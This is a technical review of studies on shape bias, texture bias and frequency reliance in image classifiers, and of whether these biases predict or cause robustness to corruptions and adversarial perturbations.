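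Kim, Lee and colleagues checked REFINED-BIAS on 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. They expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape and adversarial training to leave it unchanged, and the results matched all five expectations. This support is limited because the researchers set the expectations themselves and two of the groups contained only three networks each.

The result also depended on the choice of classes. With classes that had no distinctive shape or texture, adversarial training produced a significant change, but none of the four shape-oriented methods did. The researchers take this as a reason to use distinctive classes. It also means the scores may not describe how a network recognises the many objects whose shape and texture are both only moderately informative.

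### Three methods on the same kinds of training

ResNet-50 gives the clearest comparison because all three methods have results for it. The modern networks in the second row use recipes from the same set but may not be identical. The last two rows have no published figures for the suppression columns.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Cue conflict: shape bias, % | Accuracy kept without texture, % | Accuracy kept without local shape, % | REFINED-BIAS: shape | REFINED-BIAS: texture |
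|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22 | 80 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe | 21 | 87 | 62 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 37 | – | – | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 64 | – | – | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Whether a standard ResNet-50 relies more on shape or texture depends on how reliance is measured. The network follows texture when the two cues conflict, but it loses more accuracy when local shapes are shuffled than when texture is suppressed, and it recognises the two cues about equally well when each appears alone. These results can all be true because favouring a cue, depending on it and being able to use it are different properties.

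The modern training recipe greatly improved recognition of shape alone and somewhat improved recognition of texture alone, but barely changed shape bias. Models trained with each of the eight modern recipes that Kim, Lee and colleagues tested had slightly lower shape bias than models trained the ordinary way. A researcher using only the cue-conflict score would miss most of what the recipes changed.

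Training on stylized pictures raised both shape bias and shape sensitivity, so the evidence for that effect does not come from cue-conflict images alone. But Kim, Lee and colleagues report that the suppression test gave the opposite result for a group of three networks trained to favour shape, two of them on stylized pictures. Two methods also agree on event distillation. Kihara and colleagues found that their student network lost accuracy faster than the ordinary one as they shuffled smaller pieces of the image, as expected from its higher shape bias. They still describe the result as a shift in preference, because the cue-conflict score does not prove that the network needs texture less.

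Shape bias and cue sensitivity differ most for adversarial training, which nearly tripled shape bias in the table but slightly lowered sensitivity to both shape and texture. All 12 adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to texture than the ordinary ResNet-50, and nine were also less sensitive to shape. Part of the rise in shape bias may therefore come from reduced sensitivity to texture, as in the example of the damaged network.

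That cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also made ResNet-50 better at recognising silhouettes in tests by Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen. A silhouette has a large filled area, while a REFINED-BIAS shape image has only thin contours, so adversarially trained networks may use large outlines better without becoming better at line drawings. This would also fit their slightly lower accuracy on sketches in experiments by Kihara and colleagues. The expectation that adversarial training should leave shape preference unchanged now looks doubtful.

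Results for very narrow receptive fields are more consistent. BagNets with fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels had shape biases of 5% to 7%. Their shape sensitivity in REFINED-BIAS was 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24 respectively, and their texture sensitivity was between 0.72 and 0.80. Since BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, this is fairly good evidence that a network needs a larger field to recognise shapes.

Kim, Lee and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.94 between theoretical receptive field size and shape sensitivity across convolutional architectures. Much of that trend comes from networks whose fields are smaller than the image. ResNet-34's field is about twice as wide as those of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but all three have shape sensitivities between 0.56 and 0.57. ResNet-101 reaches 0.66, but it is also deeper and more accurate.

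On both newer methods, training can also account for most of the advantage that transformers appear to have over an ordinary ResNet-50. ViT-B, with global attention, has a shape sensitivity of 0.72, while Swin-B, with local windows, reaches 0.80. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute Swin's higher score to the way it builds up from local to global information. However, both transformers were trained with modern augmentation, and a ResNet-50 with a modern recipe reaches 0.83 without attention. In the suppression test, ViT and the modern ResNet-50 kept almost the same accuracy without local shape.

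## Whether feature reliance predicts or causes robustness

Adversarial training raises both a network's shape bias and its accuracy under attack. The two scores will therefore tend to correlate in a collection that includes adversarially trained networks, even if reliance on shape does nothing to stop an attack. Claims that a kind of reliance matters for robustness can mean three things:

- Correlation. Networks with more of this reliance tend to be more robust.
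- Prediction. The reliance score shows which of two new networks will be more robust, even if they were trained in different ways, and adds something to what clean accuracy already shows.
- Cause. Changing the reliance while keeping everything else the same changes robustness.

A score that predicts robustness would help people choose between networks, even if the relationship is only a correlation. But training a network to rely on different features is justified only if the change in reliance causes it to become more robust.

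### 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in training

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, none of them trained on images from outside ImageNet. Fifteen were adversarially trained at increasing strengths, twelve used data augmentation, ten used modern training recipes, six used contrastive learning methods such as SimCLR, and three trained on stylized pictures. The other two were an ordinary ResNet-50 and one whose convolution filters stayed random.

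They measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images. To measure frequency reliance, they removed either the high or the low frequencies from the test photographs at four cut-offs, then divided the average accuracy across the cut-offs by the accuracy on the unaltered photographs. A network's low-frequency reliance is the share of its accuracy it keeps when only the low frequencies remain. They also measured the critical band, the range of frequencies at which noise disrupts recognition.

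The robustness tests fell into four groups:

- Familiar photographs: the ImageNet validation set, a relabelled version of it, and ImageNet-V2.
- Damaged or difficult photographs: ImageNet-C, a second set with ten other corruptions, and ImageNet-A.
- Changed styles: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet.
- Attack: projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.5/255.

Shape bias fell steadily as accuracy on familiar photographs rose. Among networks without adversarial training, the only other accuracy it tracked was on images with changed styles, and that correlation was moderate. Even this correlation may partly reflect the networks' training data, because three of them had trained on images like those in Stylized-ImageNet. Two of those three scored 91% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 37% for the ordinary network.

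Shape bias is a poor guide to robustness, as individual networks show. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. DeepAugment and AugMix are methods of distorting training images, and SwAV is a contrastive learning method.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-Sketch | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe | 0.17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 28.4 | 39.9 |
| SwAV | 0.18 | 75.3 | 41.5 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
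| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 | 18.4 |
| Noise | 0.51 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 20.0 | 48.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 | 0.54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 23.1 | 65.3 |
| Stylized pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 | 12.3 |

Three networks with a shape bias of just over 0.5 differ by 22 points on ImageNet-C. The network with the highest shape bias is the least robust to attack and slightly worse than the ordinary network on corruptions.

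Frequency reliance predicted robustness somewhat better. Across all 48 networks, low-frequency reliance correlated with accuracy under attack but not meaningfully with the other groups. The link is plausible because attacks on ImageNet networks mostly change high frequencies. Among networks without adversarial training, low-frequency reliance correlated moderately with every group except familiar photographs.

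Networks that relied more on high frequencies showed the opposite pattern, with higher accuracy in every group except attack. The gains levelled off or reversed once a network could recognise some images from high frequencies alone. Most of the networks kept no more than 2% of their clean accuracy on images containing only high frequencies, so the rankings depend on tiny differences.

Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the others. As their shape bias rose, their accuracy first rose and then fell. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best against attacks, but a simpler explanation is that the test attacks were small. The network trained against changes of 8/255, with a shape bias of 0.72, kept 52.6% accuracy under attack, while the network trained against 1/255 kept 66.4%. However, the first network's accuracy was only 54.5%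 without an attack, so it lost just 2 points, compared with 5.7 for the second. A larger attack, such as 4/255, might well reverse their order.

The attack was also coarse. Its step size was four times the permitted change, so each step pushed nearly every pixel to one end of its allowed range. A finer search or AutoAttack might give lower scores and a different ranking.

No single score explained all four groups, and Gavrikov and Keuper report similar results for a smaller set of vision transformers. Clean accuracy was a better predictor, and its correlation with the other test sets averaged 0.79, excluding Stylized-ImageNet and the attack. A reliance score would need to improve on this to be useful for prediction, and the study did not test whether combining reliance with clean accuracy does so.

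The correlations are harder to interpret because it is uncertain what shape bias scores measure. Cue-conflict scores and REFINED-BIAS give different results for adversarial training, and Kim, Lee and colleagues found a significant effect of training on images with conflicting cues only when they used REFINED-BIAS (p = 0.018, versus p = 0.181 with cue-conflict scores). If the cue-conflict scores of adversarially trained networks partly reflect something other than shape, correlations computed from those scores do too.

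### Raising shape bias with edge maps

Training on the stylized images of Geirhos and colleagues increased both the network's shape bias and the variety of its training data, so either could explain the better results on ImageNet-C. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam et al., 2021) separated the two by increasing shape bias without adding styles.

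They used an edge detector to turn photographs into black-and-white edge maps, which keep outlines and remove texture. They also made stylized edge maps by applying painting styles to the edges, and blended these half and half with the original photographs to restore natural texture. The main experiment used ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. They trained each network first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% clean accuracy, so clean accuracy does not explain the differences.

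The table shows, for each network, how many of 100 cue-conflict images it classified by shape and how many by texture, the resulting shape bias, and its average accuracy over the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6 |
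| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylized edges | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias but lowered corruption accuracy by 2.7 points. Training on the blended images gave the best corruption accuracy but fewer shape answers than training on any other altered set. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as strong augmentation and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

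Four of the rows come close to a two-by-two experiment. Adding varied styles raised corruption accuracy by 14.3 points when natural texture was present and 9.8 points when it was absent. Removing natural texture lowered accuracy by 2.7 points without the styles and 7.2 points with them. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

Whether the edge-map network is more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs depends on how shape bias is measured. Mummadi and colleagues say it is, because it gave more shape answers. By the usual ratio it is less shape-biased, at 0.75 compared with 0.94, because it also gave more texture answers. A patch-shuffling test supports their description, since shuffling a 4×4 grid lowered the edge-map network's accuracy more than the other network's. The comparison with ordinary training does not depend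 on the measure, because edge maps raised shape bias by both measures without improving robustness.

Mummadi and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the comparison with a different normalisation method and with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. In each case, edge maps greatly increased the number of shape answers and lowered corruption accuracy by 0.5 to 7 points.

These experiments show that raising shape bias is not enough to improve corruption robustness, but they do not prove that shape reliance has no effect. Edge maps also remove colour and shading, and a network that relies on thin edges may be fragile when noise or blur damages those edges, as Kihara and colleagues suggested for their event student. This weakness could hide a modest benefit from using shape.

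Another experiment supports a broader causal claim about feature reliance. The researchers froze the ordinary network's convolution weights and retrained only the scale and shift that its normalisation layers apply to each channel. When they retrained on images with one kind of corruption, accuracy on that corruption rose from 43.0% to 77.3% for Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% for speckle noise. Retraining on stylized images instead increased the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400.

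Since the convolution weights stayed the same, the network seems to have learned useful features but relied on them too little. Changing which features a network relies on can therefore improve robustness a great deal, even if a general shift from texture to shape does not. However, the network saw the test corruption during retraining, and a new scale or shift in an early layer also changes the features that later layers compute.

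*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) also finds, across convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models, that a higher shape bias does not necessarily bring higher corruption robustness. Accuracy on images without shape or texture cues was a better predictor, but like the suppression test, it partly measures robustness itself.

The older view that shape bias improves robustness still motivates new methods. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) aims to improve corruption robustness by raising shape bias, and *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites a general link between shape bias and robustness to unfamiliar data. If either method improved robustness, showing that shape bias caused the gain would require a comparison network with equally varied training but no increase in shape bias.

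### The critical band

Shape and texture are hard to separate cleanly, but researchers can control spatial frequency exactly. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) applies a method from hearing and vision research to find which frequencies people and networks use.

They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added noise confined to one octave, a range in which the highest frequency is twice the lowest. They tested seven octaves and four strengths of noise. For each octave, they found how much noise reduced accuracy to 50% when the observer chose between 16 categories. If a little noise reduces accuracy that far, the observer depends on those frequencies. They fitted a bell curve to the seven results to estimate the width of the critical band, its centre, and how sensitive recognition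 is to noise at the centre.

Fourteen people had a critical band one octave wide, the same width earlier studies found for recognising letters. The 76 networks had bands between 2.3 and 6.0 octaves wide, so noise at very high or very low frequencies disrupted them but not people. Networks with narrower bands had a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias, and the three numbers together explained 51%.

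For adversarially trained networks, the three numbers explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack. But these were only ten networks, all the same ResNet-50 design trained at different strengths, and with ten networks, three unrelated measures would explain about a third of the variation by chance. Stronger training also widened the band and made the networks more robust to attack, so band width and robustness would correlate even if neither affected the other.

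Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the band to match people's might make networks more robust. But in their own results, the networks most robust to attacks had the widest bands. They leave open whether the relationship is causal.

Gavrikov and Keuper found that the test makes the bands of adversarially trained networks look too wide. These networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise, so their accuracy easily falls below 50%. To correct for this, Gavrikov and Keuper divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy on noise-free low-contrast images. They also used all 50,000 validation images for each kind of noise, instead of about 30, and all 1,000 classes instead of 16 categories.

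With these changes, narrower bands correlated with higher accuracy on familiar and corrupted photographs, while wider bands correlated with robustness to attack. The centre of the band did not correlate with any group of tests. Scoring the same 48 networks by the original method left no reasonable correlation outside the adversarially trained group. Keeping the architecture fixed may explain part of the difference, because the 76 earlier networks included transformers and very large convolutional networks.

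The revised test is still crude. At least a dozen networks have the same bandwidth, 4.74 octaves, probably because the method uses only a few noise strengths. One fitted band is 10.5 octaves wide, although the noise covered only seven. Neither study narrowed a network's band directly to see whether robustness changed.

### Blurring images before classification

A blur filter removes high frequencies from an image, so it changes the cues available to a network without changing the network. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses such filters to investigate why Imagen, an image generator adapted for classification, classifies images in an unusually human-like way. Imagen has a shape bias of 0.99, which other researchers had attributed to its training as a generator. But Imagen also shrinks every image to 64×64 pixels, which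 removes fine detail.

Wolff and colleagues applied blurring or shrinking to the test images for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a transformer trained on images and their captions. They measured shape bias, accuracy over 17 sets of altered images, and error consistency, which shows whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

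Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 72% of the time, they would agree on about 60% of images by chance. If they actually agreed on 75%, their error consistency would be about 0.38.

| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
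| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64×64 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Blurring raised shape bias to the human level and made the network's mistakes more like people's, but it lowered accuracy by 6 points and so reduced average robustness. Robustness to particular corruptions, such as fine noise, could still have improved.

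Shape bias rose steadily with stronger blur, while error consistency peaked and then fell. Most of the other networks followed the same pattern. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.8 with no extra training, so a high shape bias does not require generative training.

The researchers also searched for the filter that gives the highest error consistency and found that it, too, mostly keeps low frequencies. They think blurring works because it resembles how the eye and early visual system filter an image seen for only a fifth of a second.

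Past a certain point, matching human errors conflicts with robustness, because a classifier that is always right cannot share any of people's mistakes. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark is 0.674, and that a network must have an accuracy of 0.67 to reach it, so a more robust network would have to match human errors less closely.

This is useful causal evidence because the network's weights never changed. It shows that pushing decisions towards shape by removing fine detail does not make a network more accurate on altered images in general. It doesn't test a network that has learned to use shape better, because blurring only removes information. Wolff and colleagues did not test attacks either. A filter would block some high-frequency changes, but an attacker who knew about the filter could use low frequencies, which pass through it.

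### Frequency shortcuts

Dividing the spectrum into high and low frequencies may be too coarse, because a network can recognise a class from a few scattered frequencies. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) defines a frequency shortcut as a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise most images of a class. These shortcuts mostly correspond to textures.

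The search starts by dividing the spectrum into large blocks and repeatedly choosing 60% of them at random. For each class, it keeps the selections that give the network the lowest error, divides them into smaller blocks and repeats the process. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). If the network still recognises the class from these frequencies at a rate above a chosen threshold, the class counts as having a shortcut. The search takes about 220 hours for ImageNet, compared with an estimated 8,500 for an earlier method that tested one frequency at a time.

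Both convolutional networks and transformers had learned shortcuts. The models could do well on classes with shortcuts when the test sets kept most of the natural texture, but the shortcuts hindered recognition in drawings and other renditions. How robust a model looks when it relies on shortcuts can therefore depend on the benchmark.

*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) had found a similar effect by testing networks on classes related to those in their training set. The networks had above-average results on tabby cats and fishing vessels, which resemble the Siamese cats and container ships seen in training. On horses, which stood in for zebras, they still showed the effects of a shortcut. Larger networks and augmentation did not always remove the problem.

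Frequency shortcuts might explain why some reliance on high frequencies was associated with better results in the study of 48 networks. Gavrikov and Keuper raise this possibility but doubt that so many different test sets contain the same shortcuts. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio compare different classes, so their results do not establish cause. Classes with a distinctive texture may be harder to recognise in a drawing. A stronger test would remove a class's shortcut during training and measure how accuracy on drawings of that class changes.

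### Changing reliance with a prompt

Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, allow another kind of intervention. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) prompted such models to name the object in cue-conflict images. Most chose the shape more often than the texture, with shape biases between 53% and 74% when picking from a list of classes.

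The researchers then changed the instruction, for example by asking the model to identify the main shape. They also had a language model write and improve prompts automatically. Prompts alone lowered shape bias to as little as 49% and raised it to as much as 72% without significantly affecting accuracy, measured as the share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Steering towards texture was often easier than steering towards shape.

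Shape bias in these models therefore depends on the question as well as the image. Changing the prompt is a good way to test whether shape reliance causes robustness, because the weights and the image stay the same. If it does, a prompt that increases shape reliance should also raise accuracy on corrupted photographs or sketches. The published experiments measure the change in reliance but not its effect on robustness. Such a test would also need a control prompt of similar length and detail, because wording can affect accuracy for other reasons.

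### Whether a bias helps in combination

Gavrikov and Keuper point out that a bias which cannot improve robustness alone may still help in combination with something else. This is possible in principle. For example, using shape might help under noise only if the network can also detect outlines through the noise. Networks with just one of these abilities would gain nothing, so a study of one bias at a time would find little or no correlation.

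Robustness may come from being able to use many cues, so that some remain when a corruption removes others. The most robust network on ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, fits this idea. It kept 84% of its clean accuracy on low-frequency images, the highest share of the 48 networks, and 9% on high-frequency images, far more than most. Its shape bias was balanced, at 0.52.

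But the same training could have produced all of these results separately. The frequency scores are also partly circular, because removing high frequencies is much like the blur in ImageNet-C.

Mummadi and colleagues provide a more direct test of the link between shape bias and robustness to corruptions. They trained networks on edge maps and then on stylized photographs, to strongly encourage the use of shape while also providing varied images. These networks gave more shape answers than networks trained on stylized photographs alone, but their accuracy on corrupted images was 2.6 to 6.1 points lower in all six settings tested. The settings covered four architectures and included a version with 200 classes, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

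The combination argument is therefore weak for this pair of treatments, though it hasn't been ruled out for others. Testing it requires choosing the combination in advance, because with several reliance scores and only 48 networks, a search through all possible pairs would probably find some that fit by chance. A fairer test would fit the relationship on networks trained with some methods and use it to predict the robustness of networks trained with other methods.

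### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A causal test needs two sets of training images that are equally varied and equally distorted but differ in how well texture predicts the label. Style transfer between photographs could provide them. In one set, each photograph would take its texture from a photograph of another class, so texture would no longer predict the label. In the other set, each photograph would take its texture from another photograph of the same class, so texture would remain predictive. Neither set would look as unnatural as edge maps.

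Researchers would train the same architecture on each set for the same number of steps, with several random seeds. They could then vary the share of photographs with a mismatched texture from none to all. If reliance on shape improves robustness, robustness should rise as that share grows. If variety improves robustness instead, the two sets should give similar results. Textures from other classes would give each class a wider range of styles, so the researchers would also need to match that range between the two sets.

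The experiment should use at least two methods to confirm that shape reliance has changed, since cue-conflict scores and single-cue tests can disagree. Robustness tests should cover corruptions, sketches and AutoAttack, and the results should include clean accuracy, which is needed to calculate effective robustness. The AutoAttack test would probably require adversarial training on both sets, because the accuracy of ordinary networks falls to near zero at the usual perturbation limits.

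Changing reliance after training would independently test whether it affects robustness. Researchers could freeze a network's features and retrain only its final layer, once to favour features that indicate shape and once to favour those that indicate texture. This method has different side effects from altering the training images, so if both methods changed robustness by similar amounts for the same change in reliance, reliance itself would be the most likely cause. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with and without noise in training to check whether changing reliance and adding noise together improve robustness by more than the sum of their separate effects.
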